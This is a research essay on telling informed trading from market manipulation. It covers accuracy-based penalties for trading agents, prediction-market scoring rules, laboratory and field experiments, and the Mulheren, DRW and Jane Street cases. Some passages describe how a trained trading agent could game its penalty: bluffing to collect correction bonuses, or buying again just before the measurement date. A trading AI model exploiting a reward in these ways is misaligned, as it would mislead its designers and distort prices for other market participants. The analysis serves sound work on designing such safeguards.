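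Back and colleagues built an estimator that uses both orders and prices. Their estimated probability of private news rises around earnings announcements and while activists are buying, so it detects some informed trading that PIN seems to miss. But across stocks, their estimates of how often private news occurs are not positively correlated with those from PIN and similar models. *Cross sectional Identification of Informed Trading* also combines orders with price impact, and aims to measure informed trading in each security on each day.

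A designer would also have trouble using Back and colleagues' model to judge one agent, because its estimate of the probability of good news depends on the model's parameters and everyone's total net purchases. The only traders in the model are noise traders and an investor who may have private news. Suppose there is private news on half of all days, and it is equally likely to be good or bad. The day then starts with a 25% chance of good news. If net purchases by midday reach one standard deviation of a full day's noise trading, the estimate rises to about 68%. It would rise by the same amount if the buyer knew nothing and held a contract that paid her more when the price went up.

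## Can the penalty be tied to value revealed later?

A takeover price or an election result eventually shows what an asset was worth. A designer who is willing to wait for this value V can use it to judge what the agent did to the price. An accuracy-based penalty charges the agent for the error it added:

charge = c × [(P − V)² − (P0 − V)²]

The first square is the error in the observed price, and the second is what the error would have been without the agent. If the agent made the price more accurate, the charge is negative and the agent receives a bonus. The calculations below are our own, based on Kyle's one-round market, except where we name another source.

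### Charging for added error

Since P = P0 + G, the expression in brackets equals

G² − 2G(V − P0).

The first term is the gap penalty. The second lowers the total when the agent moves the price toward value and raises it when the agent moves the price away. Both traders in the matched pair leave a gap of 0.5. V − P0 averages 1 for the informed trader, so the expression averages 0.25 − 1 = −0.75, while for the contract holder V − P0 averages zero and the expression averages +0.25.

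To see how this changes their orders, let c = 2 and hold λ at 0.5. The informed trader, who gains m = v − p0 per share before impact, now expects

mx − λx² − c(λ²x² − 2λxm),

and her best order is

x = m(1 + 2cλ)/(2λ(1 + cλ)).

The informed trader buys 1.5 shares instead of 1 and closes three quarters of the mispricing instead of half. The contract holder gets no credit on average, so her order falls from 1 share to half a share, as it did under the gap penalty. As c grows, the informed trader's order approaches the size that would move the expected price to v, and the contract holder's order approaches zero.

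If every informed trader faced this charge, market makers would adjust. With S = s = 1 and the informed trader alone with the noise traders, the results are:

| | λ | Unresolved variance |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Gap penalty, c = 2.31 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| Accuracy-based penalty, c = 2.31 | 0.43 | 0.25 |

The two penalties make trading equally cheap for noise traders, but the accuracy-based penalty leaves only a third as much uncertainty as the other. It does this by paying the informed trader an average bonus of about 2.17, five times what she makes from trading. In training the bonus is only a number, but an exchange would have to fund it.

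The designer may not need to know the no-agent price, P0. The agent can't change (P0 − V)² as long as its trading doesn't affect V. Leaving that term out lowers the agent's total reward but doesn't change its best order, so a charge of c(P − V)² gives the same incentives. The term is still useful because it removes errors that the agent didn't cause. For the contract holder, it cuts the standard deviation of the charge (before multiplying by c) from about 2.1 to 1.1, so the designer needs only about 30% as many episodes to measure the average charge equally well.

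Hedgers do no better under the accuracy-based penalty than under the gap penalty. A hedger who buys one share without information is charged c × 0.25 on average, the same as the contract holder. The accuracy-based penalty separates informed trades from uninformed ones, but not a manipulator from someone who has money to invest.

### One episode says little

The contract holder is charged only when V − P0 is below 0.25. Her order doesn't depend on V, so she gets a bonus by luck in about 41% of episodes. The informed trader is charged in about 7% of episodes, when her purchase makes the price less accurate.

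Counting only the positive charges would avoid giving bonuses to manipulators and would still separate the contract holder from the informed trader. The contract holder would be charged nothing 41% of the time, but her average charge would rise from 0.25 to 0.58 (before multiplying by c), while the informed trader's would be only 0.015. However, the informed trader would lose the bonus that made her trade more, and small hedgers would be charged far more than before. For an uninformed order that moves the price by 5 cents, the average charge would rise from 0.0025 to 0.046. Even a tiny order moves the price the wrong way about half the time, and without bonuses for the other half, the charges would no longer cancel out.

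Measuring whether an agent is informed takes many trades when its information is weak. Suppose the price moves in the agent's favor by an average of 5 basis points (0.05%) after it trades, with a standard deviation of 200. The number of independent trades needed for this average to reach 1.96 standard errors is

(1.96 × 200/5)² ≈ 6,100.

At ten independent trades a day, that takes about two and a half years. Even then, a standard test would miss the edge half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 12,500 trades. Ten trades based on the same forecast would count as little more than one independent trade.

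### Paying people to improve a forecast

Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, already use a version of this charge with the sign reversed. Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, proposed paying traders for improving a shared forecast that anyone can change. Once the outcome is known, his market scoring rule pays each trader the score of her new forecast minus the score of the one it replaced.

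Take an event that either happens (V = 1) or doesn't (V = 0). With a suitable scale, Hanson's quadratic rule pays

(previous forecast − V)² − (new forecast − V)².

This is the accuracy-based charge with its sign reversed, c = 1, and the previous forecast in place of P0. A trader who raises the forecast from 50% to 70% gains 0.16 if the event happens and loses 0.24 if it doesn't. On average, she gains 0.04 if the true probability is 70% and loses 0.04 if it is 50%.

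If only one person knows something about an event, she may find nobody willing to trade with her in an ordinary market, so her information never reaches the price. To solve this, Hanson proposed a market scoring rule, under which a patron pays for the information. Each trader in effect pays off the previous one, so the patron's cost depends only on how much the last forecast improves on the first, no matter how many people trade.

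The rule makes manipulation costly but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose an uninformed trader who trades last also gains h for each unit by which she raises the final forecast. Her expected profit from raising it by G is hG − G², so she raises it by h/2. A designer therefore has to consider the agent's possible external positions when choosing c. Huang and Shoham, in *Price Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, study the extreme case of a manipulator who doesn't care about losses in the market. She imitates traders who have received the most favorable information, and no charge would deter her. They propose limiting how far the price can move in one trade.

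*Market manipulation with outside incentives* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2014) studies a two-person market with a similar incentive. Alice trades first and also gains from a higher final forecast, for example because she sells flu vaccines and the government will use the market's forecast of the flu season to decide how many to buy. Bob has his own information and trades second. If Bob knows about her incentive, there can be equilibria in which the final forecast reflects everything both of them know. Depending on her information, Alice may have to take a deliberate loss to convince Bob that her information is real. Other equilibria lose some of her information. If Bob isn't sure whether Alice has an outside incentive, and it would be large if she did, no equilibrium reveals everything. Similarly, the contract holder's profit in Kyle's market depended on the market makers not knowing her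 position.

### Making the error, then fixing it

Hanson noted that his analysis ignored one strategy, in which a trader's forecast can influence other people's forecasts and so affect what she earns by trading again.

In *Gaming Prediction Markets*, Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues (2009) work out when this matters, using a rule that pays the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. In one example, Alice and Bob each see their own coin flip, and the market forecasts whether both coins are heads. The forecast starts at 25%. Alice trades, then Bob, then Alice again.

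Suppose Alice has tails, so she knows the event won't happen. If she is honest, she lowers the forecast to zero and earns 0.29. If she pretends to have heads, she raises it to 50% and expects to lose 0.41 on that trade. Bob then lowers it to zero if he has tails and raises it if he has heads. If he had heads and fully trusted her, he would raise it to 100%, and Alice could earn an unlimited amount by correcting him. Honesty therefore can't be an equilibrium. If Alice can only tell the truth or pretend to have heads on her first trade, there is an equilibrium where she bluffs a third of the time when she has tails. Bob allows for this and raises the forecast only to 75% when he has heads, so Alice earns 1.39 by correcting him. Bob has heads half the time, so bluffing earns Alice 0.29 on average, the same as honesty.

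The choice of P0 matters for the accuracy-based penalty, as the example shows. If the designer judges each order against the price just before it, Alice can make that price less accurate and then collect a bonus for correcting it. With the quadratic rule and a trusting Bob, bluffing would earn her 0.31 and honesty 0.06. If P0 is instead the price that would have prevailed had she never traded, she gets the same bonus under either plan, because both end with a forecast of zero. The penalty then gives her no extra reason to bluff, although she might still bluff for the trading profit.

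Whether traders want to bluff also depends on how their information is related. Suppose the market forecasts whether a manufacturer used good or bad materials, and each customer sees only whether her own product breaks. Once the quality of the materials is known, one product breaking gives no further information about whether another will. Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues prove that in cases like this, the only equilibrium is one where everyone trades honestly at the first opportunity. The customers' observations partly duplicate one another, so waiting costs them money. In the coin example, neither coin gives any information about the other, and each becomes more useful once the other is known, so Alice prefers to let Bob reveal his first.

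They propose reducing the payments for later trades. By our calculation, halving the payment for Alice's second trade in the coin game would reduce her bluffing from a third of the time to a fifteenth. They also prove that, in longer games between two traders, such a discount makes the forecast approach the one that combines both traders' information. But an agent that learned something late would also be paid less for revealing it.

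### Experiments with manipulators

Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter tested manipulation in a laboratory market in 2006. As Chen, Gao and colleagues describe it, participants had different private information about an asset's value. In one version, half of them also received a payment that rose with the median trading price. Everyone knew such traders existed, but not who they were. The manipulators tried to raise the price, but the other traders became willing to trade at lower prices, and the manipulation didn't make prices less accurate.

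Oprea and Porter (2008), in *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, added observers who had no information of their own and had to forecast the asset's value from its price. Some traders had an incentive to influence those forecasts and tried to move prices, but Oprea and Porter found no evidence that the forecasts became less accurate.

If other traders fully offset a manipulator's orders, the observed price equals the no-agent price, so she pays no charge under either penalty. Manipulators may even make prices more accurate on average. In *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy*, Hanson and Oprea (2009) add a manipulator to a model like Kyle's and let traders decide whether to become informed. Greater uncertainty about the manipulator's target price can improve accuracy because it makes informed trading more profitable, which encourages traders to do research.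 The accuracy-based penalty would miss this benefit if the designer calculated P0 by removing one manipulator's orders and leaving everyone's information unchanged.

Tying the penalty to value revealed later would also miss some harm. In *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021) asked participants acting as managers to make decisions using market prices. When manipulators were present, the managers made too little use of the information in prices. Suspecting manipulation led to worse decisions even when there was none.

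The laboratory results may not carry over to larger and slower markets. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, ran an experiment on Manifold, a website where people bet in a currency that they could donate to charity but not cash out. They randomly assigned 817 markets, each with at least ten traders, to three groups. They placed bets that raised the forecast by 5 percentage points in one group and lowered it by 5 in another, and they left the third alone. The bets contained no information, so any lasting difference between the groups had to come from the bets.

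The difference between the raised and lowered groups started at 10 points and shrank to 7.5 after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days. Forecasts recovered more in markets with more traders and in markets where another forecasting site covered the same question. A follow-up with a currency that people could exchange for dollars gave broadly similar results. By contrast, when the economist Colin Camerer placed and then canceled large racetrack bets in an earlier experiment, their effect vanished within about 20 minutes. Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that racetrack bettors may largely agree on what the odds should be, which would make the odds harder to manipulate.

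### When a later price stands in for value

The Manifold results are a problem for a designer who uses a later price as V. Suppose a fraction r of an uninformed trader's impact remains when she measures that price. The average charge before multiplying by c is then

G² − 2G × rG = (1 − 2r)G².

If more than half of the impact remains, the uninformed trader gets a bonus. On Rasooly and Rozzi's figures, the charge for their random bets would have been:

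| Price used as V | Impact remaining | Average charge |
|---|---|---|
| After a week | 75% | −0.50 × G² |
| After 30 days | 69% | −0.37 × G² |
| After 60 days | 56% | −0.12 × G² |

At 60 days, the remaining impact could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 82%, so the average charge could be positive. But a designer who waited a week would clearly be paying people to make random bets. A week may be long enough for some share trades, such as the institutions' cash-flow trades, whose impact faded within days. In Tsaknaki and colleagues' simulated market, no wait would be long enough, because impact never fades.

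An agent that is still trading can also keep r high on purpose. If it bought shares in March and the designer will use the June price as V, the agent can buy again just before the June measurement. This costs money, but the bonus may cover the cost.

The designer could try to subtract the agent's remaining impact and use the later no-agent price instead. This would stop uninformed trades from earning a bonus on average. But if the agent knew something nobody else had found out by June, the June no-agent price wouldn't reflect it, and the agent's average penalty would be the same as if it had known nothing.

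### Settlements, announcements and simulated values

An outcome that doesn't depend on the market price avoids this problem. Hanson assumes that people can eventually verify the outcome with little controversy, as they usually can for an election. Rasooly and Rozzi's bets couldn't have changed most of the outcomes people were betting on, such as who would win an Oscar. Few financial assets have such a clear outcome. Some do, since a bond either repays its holders or doesn't, and a completed cash takeover fixes what each share was worth.

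A settlement price is often unsuitable as the later value V. If a contract settles on the market price at the close, V is the same price P that the contract holder moved. The charge then becomes −G², which is a bonus that grows with her manipulation.

Evidence from an earnings announcement is more independent, but it covers only part of what a share is worth, so the designer still has to use the price after the announcement. That price may reflect leftover impact and unrelated news. Someone who discovers that a company's accounts are false may have to wait years for an announcement to prove it.

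Timing matters for harm as well as measurement, because Fox and colleagues argue that the damage manipulation does to price accuracy depends on when, if ever, an event such as a company disclosure corrects the price. A designer could account for this by summing the accuracy-based charge over every day until V becomes public. The informed trader would then earn more for trading ten days before the news than for trading one day before it, whereas a daily gap penalty would charge her more for trading earlier.

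Trading may also change the value. The short seller who drove a share price from 105 to 100 by getting a good project canceled is charged (100 − 100)² − (105 − 100)² = −25, which is a bonus. Comparing each price with the company's value in the same scenario, with or without him, would make the bonus larger. Without him, the company would have been worth either 120 or 90, so a price of 105 would have been wrong by 15 either way, and the charge would be −225. Canceling the project made the company easier to value, so even a perfect measure of accuracy would favor the short seller.

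Feedback can also work against a trader who is right. Suppose a vaccine seller has good evidence that a bad flu season is coming, and her trade raises the forecast. The government responds by buying more vaccine, and the season turns out to be mild. Her trade moved the forecast away from the outcome, so she pays a charge for a warning that may have helped.

Some simulators give the asset a true value that the designer can read directly. In the benchmark simulation by Shearer and colleagues, for example, trading doesn't affect this value. But the designer has to decide which moment's value to use. If the penalty uses a later value, an agent that was right at noon may be penalized for random changes that afternoon. Simulators that have only prices and orders have no true value to use.

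### In training and in live markets

In simulated training, the designer can repeat each episode as often as she likes and calculate P0 by rerunning the market without the agent. The agent learns from average rewards, so the bonuses that manipulation sometimes earns by luck slow training but don't change which strategy earns the most. If the agent has real information about V, the penalty should therefore teach it to trade more on that information and less on its external positions.

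The agent's learned behavior may not transfer well. With c = 2, the informed agent learns to trade 1.5 times as much on its information as an agent trained only for profit. If the same data source is worthless in a real market, the agent will still trade on it as if it were good. When the signal indicates a mispricing of 1, the agent will move the price by 0.75 in an essentially random direction. This adds 0.56 to the squared error on average, compared with 0.25 for the profit-only agent.

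In a live market, V may be revealed late or never. The charge would then apply only to assets whose value becomes clear, and a manipulator could move to the others. An agent's owner could hold back part of the agent's profits until the outcome is known, but if the agent's information is weak, distinguishing skill from luck might take years of trades. A bonus for accuracy would also reward an agent for trading on an illegal tip, since such trading moves the price toward value just as trading on research does.

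In either setting, the designer can adjust the penalty for hedgers. If a pension fund instructs an agent to buy 10,000 shares over ten days, the agent chooses only how to buy them. The designer can calculate the penalty for a plain schedule of 1,000 shares a day and penalize the agent only for the difference. An agent that follows the plain schedule then gets no penalty, while one that buys heavily just before a benchmark is set is penalized if this adds to the error in the price. But the designer has to be sure that the instruction came from a real need to invest, because the owner of a large external position could give the agent the same instruction.

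## How have courts and regulators separated the two in real disputes?

Courts also try to find out whether an order came from a real need to invest, and they can look beyond the price record to phone calls, testimony and accounts held elsewhere. In two of the three disputes below, hardly anyone denied that the trader had moved the price. The parties argued about why he did it, or whether the new price was wrong.

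### The Gulf & Western purchase

John Mulheren bought 75,000 shares of Gulf & Western, raising the price from $44.75 to $45 just before Boesky and Icahn sold their shares back to the company. The price without his purchases was easy to guess, because the stock had held at $44.75 all morning and only 32,200 shares had traded before his first order. Prosecutors said he bought only to raise the price, as a favor to Boesky, while Mulheren said he was investing.

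In *United States of America v. John A. Mulheren, Jr* (Judge McLaughlin, 1991), the appeals court doubted whether buying shares openly, only to move their price, was a crime under the rule prosecutors had used. The court assumed it was a crime, but decided that no rational jury could have ruled out an investment motive beyond a reasonable doubt on the evidence.

The best evidence against Mulheren was a phone call in which Boesky told him that he would not pay more than $45 for the stock and that "it would be great if it traded at 45." Mulheren replied, "I understand." Boesky's remark makes little sense as a tip, but the court thought it made no more sense as a request to manipulate the price, since Boesky would have preferred a price above $45. Prosecutors never asked Boesky what he had meant or whether he had told Mulheren about his holdings, so they had only weak evidence that Mulheren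 knew who would gain from a higher price.

The size of the purchase helped Mulheren. The specialist, the dealer responsible for the stock on the exchange floor, testified that buying 5,000 shares would "definitely" have raised the price from $44.875 to $45. His second order was for 25,000, which exposed his firm to more risk than a manipulator needed to take. He had also sold 25,000 shares short to another broker the evening before, so he had to buy that many anyway.

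The court also counted Mulheren's $64,406 loss in his favor, calling it hardly the result a manipulator seeks. Ledgerwood and Carpenter would treat a loss as a warning sign if it benefited a tied position. Here, though, that position belonged to Boesky and Icahn, and prosecutors had no evidence that Mulheren received anything in return, so his loss looks like an investment that went badly.

Prosecutors pointed out that he had made 70% of the morning's purchases up to 11:10. The court gave this little weight because almost anyone can dominate a quiet stock for an hour or two. It contrasted his trading with a case in which the defendant accounted for more than half of all trading over a year.

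The later price was weak evidence for either side. The stock closed at $43.625, below its price before Mulheren bought. That could have been his impact reversing, but Boesky and Icahn had just sold 6.7 million shares, which the court thought was bound to push the price down. Mulheren didn't sell call options to limit his losses until that afternoon. He would presumably have sold them earlier if he had known about the block sale.

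The court admitted that the case was close to the line between fair inference and speculation. It found the evidence at least as consistent with innocence as with guilt, and evidence that weak is not enough to send someone to prison. The designer of a trading agent could act on weaker evidence, because wrongly penalizing an agent does much less harm.

### What makes a price artificial?

US commodities law adds a requirement about the price itself. Under the traditional test, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) has to prove that the trader could influence the price, that an artificial price existed, and that the trader caused it and intended to. In its 1982 Indiana Farm Bureau decision, the CFTC described an artificial price as one that doesn't reflect the legitimate forces of supply and demand, which leaves open which forces are legitimate. A newer CFTC rule against manipulation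 by fraud, in force since August 2011, doesn't require an artificial price.

The CFTC tested this idea in a case against the trader Donald Wilson and his firm, DRW. In 2011 DRW held futures on interest-rate swaps, on the side that pays a fixed rate and receives a floating one, and so gains when rates rise. Almost no one else traded the futures, but similar swaps traded "over the counter," meaning privately between banks and other firms.

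The futures contract and the private swap looked alike, but holders of the futures received their gains or paid their losses every day. Suppose rates are about to rise to 6% or fall to 4%, with equal probability, and DRW's side gains $100 if they rise and loses $100 if they fall. On the swap, the $100 changes hands a year later. On the futures contract, DRW either receives $100 now and earns $6 of interest on it, or borrows $100 to pay its loss now and owes $4 of interest. The futures contract is therefore worth $1 more on average.

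The clearinghouse, which stood between buyers and sellers, set the futures' settlement price each day. According to Ropes & Gray (2018), it looked at electronic bids and offers open between 2:45 and 3:00 p.m., any trades made then, and over-the-counter rates. DRW placed many of its bids in those fifteen minutes, knowing that they would raise the settlement price and therefore the daily payments it received.

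The CFTC called this "banging the close." Sullivan & Cromwell's *CFTC v. Wilson* (2018) recounts the agency's argument that DRW knew nobody else was on the electronic platform and was in effect "yelling into an empty pit." The CFTC claimed that DRW made at least $20 million in unlawful profits.

This case had an unusually clear no-agent price. Clifford Chance's *US court affirms economic realism and rejects CFTC bid* (2018) explains that the clearinghouse would have used over-the-counter rates if nobody had bid or traded during the settlement period. The CFTC also used those rates to measure what the futures were worth. National Law Review reports that the CFTC's claim of artificial prices rested mainly on DRW's bids being higher than those rates.

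DRW answered that the futures were worth more because of the daily payments, and that its bids made the settlement price more accurate. Suppose the over-the-counter rate was 3.00%, the correct rate for the futures was 3.10%, and DRW's bids raised the settlement price from 3.00% to 3.06%. The bids would have opened a gap of 0.06 percentage points from the over-the-counter rate but reduced the error from 0.10 to 0.04. A penalty based on that gap would penalize DRW, while one based on accuracy would reward it.

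After a trial without a jury, Judge Richard Sullivan ruled for DRW in November 2018. He accepted that the firm could influence the settlement price. But FinanceFeeds' *NY Court dashes CFTC market manipulation claims against DRW Investments, Donald Wilson* reports that he found no credible evidence of what the contract was actually worth when DRW placed its bids. He also found no credible evidence that DRW had deterred other traders, and the CFTC conceded that no bid had broken the exchange's rules.

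### Why intent was not enough

The CFTC also argued, without relying on fair value, that trading intended to influence a price is illegitimate, so the resulting price is artificial by definition. Skadden (2018) reports that Sullivan rejected this theory after finding a "legitimate economic rationale" for DRW's trading.

The law lists an artificial price and intent as separate requirements. If intent alone made a price artificial, the CFTC would never have to prove anything about the price. That theory would also make an honest trader liable for bidding more because he believes a price is too low, if he knows his bid will raise it. According to Ropes & Gray, the court recognized that DRW's bids always stayed below what the firm thought the contract was worth. Bids above its own estimate would have been much harder to defend.

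DRW still had an obvious interest in a higher settlement price. Cleary Gottlieb's *District Court Issues Significant Decision on Market Manipulation Standard* notes that the bids moved the price in favor of DRW's existing positions. Aitan Goelman, the CFTC's head of enforcement at the time of the trial, describes Wilson's efforts to move the price as admitted and successful in *Decision in DRW Makes It Even Harder For The CFTC*. Skadden adds that the decision conflicts with several CFTC settlements, which treated trading intended to affect a settlement price as attempted manipulation even if the trader was also hedging.

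The ruling seems right on the evidence, but it may not help much in other markets. DRW could explain from the contract's terms why over-the-counter rates were too low, which traders usually can't do for a share. The price at which DRW closed its positions doesn't prove that it was right either. Bracewell's *Bring Out Your Dead!* reports that the firm closed them in August 2011 for about $20 million, but at the settlement price that its own bids had set.

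### The European test

Article 12 of the European Union's Market Abuse Regulation puts less weight on the trader's purpose. A trade or order is manipulation if it gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price, or if it secures, or is likely to secure, the price at an abnormal or artificial level. The trader has a defense if she can establish that she had legitimate reasons and followed a market practice the regulator accepts.

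Article 12 separately covers deception and false information. It also lists examples of manipulation, such as trading at the open or close in a way that misleads investors who rely on the displayed prices, and some disruptive or misleading algorithmic orders.

The basic test for trades and orders doesn't mention intent, so a regulator could apply it to a trading program without determining the program's intent. But the regulator would still need to show that the signals were misleading or that the price was abnormal or artificial. In DRW's case, this would raise the same dispute about what the futures were worth.

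### Jane Street's bank shares and options

In July 2025, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) issued an interim order, without first holding a hearing, that accused the US trading firm Jane Street of manipulating Bank Nifty, an index of Indian bank shares. Jane Street says it was doing index arbitrage, which means buying whichever of two related assets is cheaper and selling the other. The National Stock Exchange of India's *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025) reproduces the full order.

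SEBI's main example is January 17, 2024, when that week's index options expired. The index opened 3.2% lower after disappointing results from HDFC Bank. By 11:47, Jane Street had bought 43.7 billion rupees (about $530 million) of bank shares and futures on them. Meanwhile, it used options to build a bearish position equivalent to selling 321 billion rupees of the index, 7.3 times the size of its purchases. It then sold nearly all the shares and futures at a loss. The index fell, and the firm made 7.35 billion rupees on the day.

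SEBI says the morning purchases propped up the index, so that options traders paid too much for calls, which gain when the index rises, and too little for puts, which gain when it falls. The options market's size made it an attractive target. Its turnover that day, measured by exposure to the index, was 353 times the turnover in the shares themselves. About 1.6 million people and firms traded the options, while only 4,675 traded all three of the largest bank shares.

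The longer record also looks suspicious. From January 2023 to March 2025, Jane Street made 433 billion rupees on index options and lost 77 billion on shares and futures. This fits Ledgerwood and Carpenter's description of losing trades that benefit a larger position, but it could also fit arbitrage, in which one side often loses money while the other gains.

### How much did Jane Street move the index?

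SEBI measured Jane Street's impact by subtracting the price of the previous trade from the price of each Jane Street purchase and adding up the differences. For ICICI Bank shares, the total for the morning was +1,653 rupees. The shares opened at 994 and ended the morning about 6 rupees lower, so SEBI attributed −1,659 rupees to everyone else. For the whole index, it calculated +49,048 points for Jane Street and −49,194 for everyone else.

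These sums can't show what the price would have been without the agent. The index opened at about 46,574, so subtracting Jane Street's supposed impact would put it below zero. The totals are so large because they count the bid-ask spread repeatedly. Suppose the bid is 100.00 and the ask is 100.10. Jane Street buys at the ask, somebody else sells at the bid, and this happens 1,000 times. The method gives Jane Street an impact of +100 and everybody else −100, although the quotes never moved.

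The calculation does show that Jane Street bought aggressively. It made about 22% of its ICICI share purchases above the previous price and only 5% below it.

The square-root rule gives a more plausible, though rough, estimate. Jane Street's purchases were about 6% of the day's turnover in the bank shares and their futures, so they would have moved the index by about a quarter of a typical day's swing. If that swing was 1%, the impact was about 115 points. Selling 321 billion rupees of the index at those higher prices would bring in an extra 0.8 billion, far more than the extra cost of the shares. Moving the index could therefore have been worthwhile, though the gain is only about a tenth of the day's profit. The afternoon sales might have added to the gain.

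SEBI emphasizes the first eight minutes, when the index rose by about 600 points while Jane Street bought 5.7 billion rupees of the six largest banks' shares and futures. But 240 of those points came in the first minute, when HDFC Bank shares rose 17.75 rupees. SEBI's own method attributes 16.60 rupees of that rise to other traders.

### Testing the arbitrage explanation

Option prices in the order provide a check on the firm's explanation. Buying a call and selling a put with the same strike, or exercise price, amounts to agreeing to buy the index at that strike. The index level implied by the options is therefore the strike plus the call price minus the put price. The table uses options with a strike of 47,000.

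| End of minute | Index from share prices | Index implied by options | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:15 | 46,814 | 47,335 | 521 |
| 9:16 | 46,879 | 47,180 | 300 |
| 9:17 | 47,015 | 47,109 | 95 |
| 9:20 | 47,144 | 47,237 | 93 |
| 9:22 | 47,177 | 47,187 | 10 |

The index was more expensive in the options market than in the stock market, so an arbitrageur would have bought shares and sold the index through options. Jane Street did both, and the price difference almost disappeared. Between 9:15 and 9:22, the index rose by 363 points while the level implied by options fell by 148, so option traders weren't simply following the index up. Some of the initial price difference may come from comparing trades made at slightly different moments, but the table supports the firm's account of those few minutes.

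Arbitrage doesn't explain the size of the options position. In the first eight minutes, Jane Street sold about 15 times as much of the index through options as it bought in shares and futures. Arbitrage alone would call for roughly equal amounts. The rest was a bet that the index would fall, and anyone placing that bet gains from a higher starting price. The firm may have had good reasons to expect a fall, or it may have found options much easier to trade in large amounts than shares. But it kept buying until 11:47, long after the price difference had nearly closed. To justify the later purchases as arbitrage, it would have to show that the difference reopened.

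SEBI's choice of days makes the pattern harder to judge. It started with the 30 days when Jane Street made the most from Bank Nifty options, and chose nearly all of its 18 sample days from them. A firm with a large bearish position makes the most money when the index falls afterwards, so days chosen this way would tend to show a reversal even if the firm's trades had no impact. SEBI says it used profits only to decide where to look, not as evidence of wrongdoing. A better test would compare every expiry day, including those when Jane Street lost money.

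### Where the Jane Street case stands

SEBI ordered Jane Street to hand over 48.4 billion rupees of alleged unlawful gains and barred it from trading in India. Under the terms in SEBI's *Update on the Jane Street Interim Order* (2025), the ban would end once the firm had put that amount in escrow, which it did. According to a circular from the National Stock Exchange of India, exchanges must keep monitoring the firm until the investigation and any proceedings that follow are over.

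Jane Street appealed to India's Securities Appellate Tribunal, where it denied manipulating the market, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court* (2026). Its current appeal is about access to evidence, specifically order logs and SEBI's correspondence with the exchange. The firm points to two reviews in late 2024, one by the exchange and one by SEBI's surveillance department. Mint's *SAT to pass order in Jane Street ‘manipulation’ case on 21 October* says both reportedly found no evidence that the firm had moved the index to benefit its options. But the reviews covered only 16 and 17 of the 27 months covered by the order, according to the firm's own account in Mint's *Jane Street seeks Sebi-NSE correspondence in market manipulation case*.

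SEBI replies that it has shared what it relied on, and that details of Jane Street's counterparties are irrelevant because SEBI doesn't allege collusion. That seems reasonable for the counterparties' names, but an expert would need the times, prices and quantities of orders to replay the market without Jane Street's orders, as Farmer and Zamani did with London shares. In October 2026, the tribunal reserved its decision on the request, according to Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal*. No court has ruled on whether the trading was manipulation.

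### Which evidence mattered

| Evidence | Mulheren | DRW | Jane Street, undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position that gained from the price move | Belonged to others | Clear, but not enough | Options exposure 7.3 times the purchases |
| Losing trades | Counted in his favor | Not central | Losses on shares and futures, larger gains on options |
| Timing | Minutes before Boesky's sale | Bids in the settlement period | Mostly days when options expired |
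| Reversal | Obscured by Boesky and Icahn's sale | Not central | Sold nearly all its purchases the same day |
| Communications | Ambiguous phone call | Admitted trying to move the price | Exchange's warning in February 2025 |

In Jane Street's case, the size of the options position is stronger evidence of manipulation than SEBI's impact figures. Losing trades point to manipulation only when considered together with such a position. Jane Street's losses look suspicious because the same firm held the options. Mulheren's loss helped clear him because prosecutors couldn't connect him to anyone's gain. Selling soon after buying is weaker evidence, since an arbitrageur whose options expire that day also has to sell her shares.

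Timing and communications can show that a trader wanted to move the price. In DRW's case the CFTC had both, along with a good estimate of what the price would have been without DRW's trading, but it still lost. It lacked credible evidence of what the contract was worth, so it couldn't show that DRW had moved the price away from that value.

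## Could an audit of the agent's inputs certify its impact as informative?

Nobody could find out how many Gulf & Western shares Mulheren would have bought if Boesky had never phoned him. An auditor can answer that kind of question about a trading agent by rerunning the same program with the same news and a different external position. If the agent's order changes, the position influenced the order. The procedure and calculations below are ours unless we name another source.

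### What the auditor sees

An auditor working with the agent's designer can see the agent's data feeds, positions, reward and code, which market makers can't. The data feeds show what the agent could have known and when. The positions show what it stood to gain from a price move, and the reward shows what the designer trained it to pursue. The auditor can also rerun the agent using the code, including the trained weights. She could tell the matched pair apart at once, because only the informed trader has a feed that reports v and only the contract holder has contracts.

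She would start by listing every input, its source and the time it reached the agent. Arrival times matter because suppliers often correct their figures later, and a test on corrected figures would make the agent look better informed than it was. For an agent that trades wheat, part of the list might be:

| Input | Source and time | Can the agent's trading change it? | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop forecast | Weather firm, 6:00 a.m. | No | Outside signal |
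| Recent prices and order book | Exchange, continuous | Yes | Partly the agent's own effect |
| Its own unfilled orders | Agent's records, continuous | Yes | The agent's own effect |
| Contracts that settle on the wheat price | Owner's accounts, previous evening | No | External position |
| Minutes until settlement | Clock | No | Timing |

The clock contains no information about the value of wheat, but a benchmark manipulator needs it to know when to buy.

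Recent prices are harder to classify because they include the effect of the agent's own trades. Suppose the agent buys one share for every dollar the price rose in the previous minute, and each share it buys raises the price by 50 cents. If it buys one share for some other reason, it then buys half a share because the price rose, then a quarter, and so on. In total it buys two shares and raises the price by $1, although only the first share had a cause outside the agent. An auditor who treated recent prices as outside information would wrongly attribute the other purchases to market data. She could subtract the agent's estimated impact from the prices before testing them, but that requires an estimate of the no-agent price.

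### Does the signal predict value?

The auditor also has to check that the outside signals are informative, and she can't use prices from periods when the agent was trading on those signals. Suppose the signal is a random number and the agent buys one share whenever it equals 1. If each share bought raises the price by 50 cents, a signal of 1 will seem to predict a rise of 50 cents. She should therefore use prices from periods when the agent wasn't trading, or a simulation in which the asset has a true value.

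An auditor needs about 780 independent periods to have an 80% chance of detecting a signal as weak as a 0.1 correlation with later changes in value. If she tests 200 worthless inputs at the usual 5% level, about 10 will seem to work by chance, so she should retest every input that passes, using new data.

If nobody else has the signal, a later price may not reflect it, so the auditor would have to wait for an outcome such as an official harvest figure.

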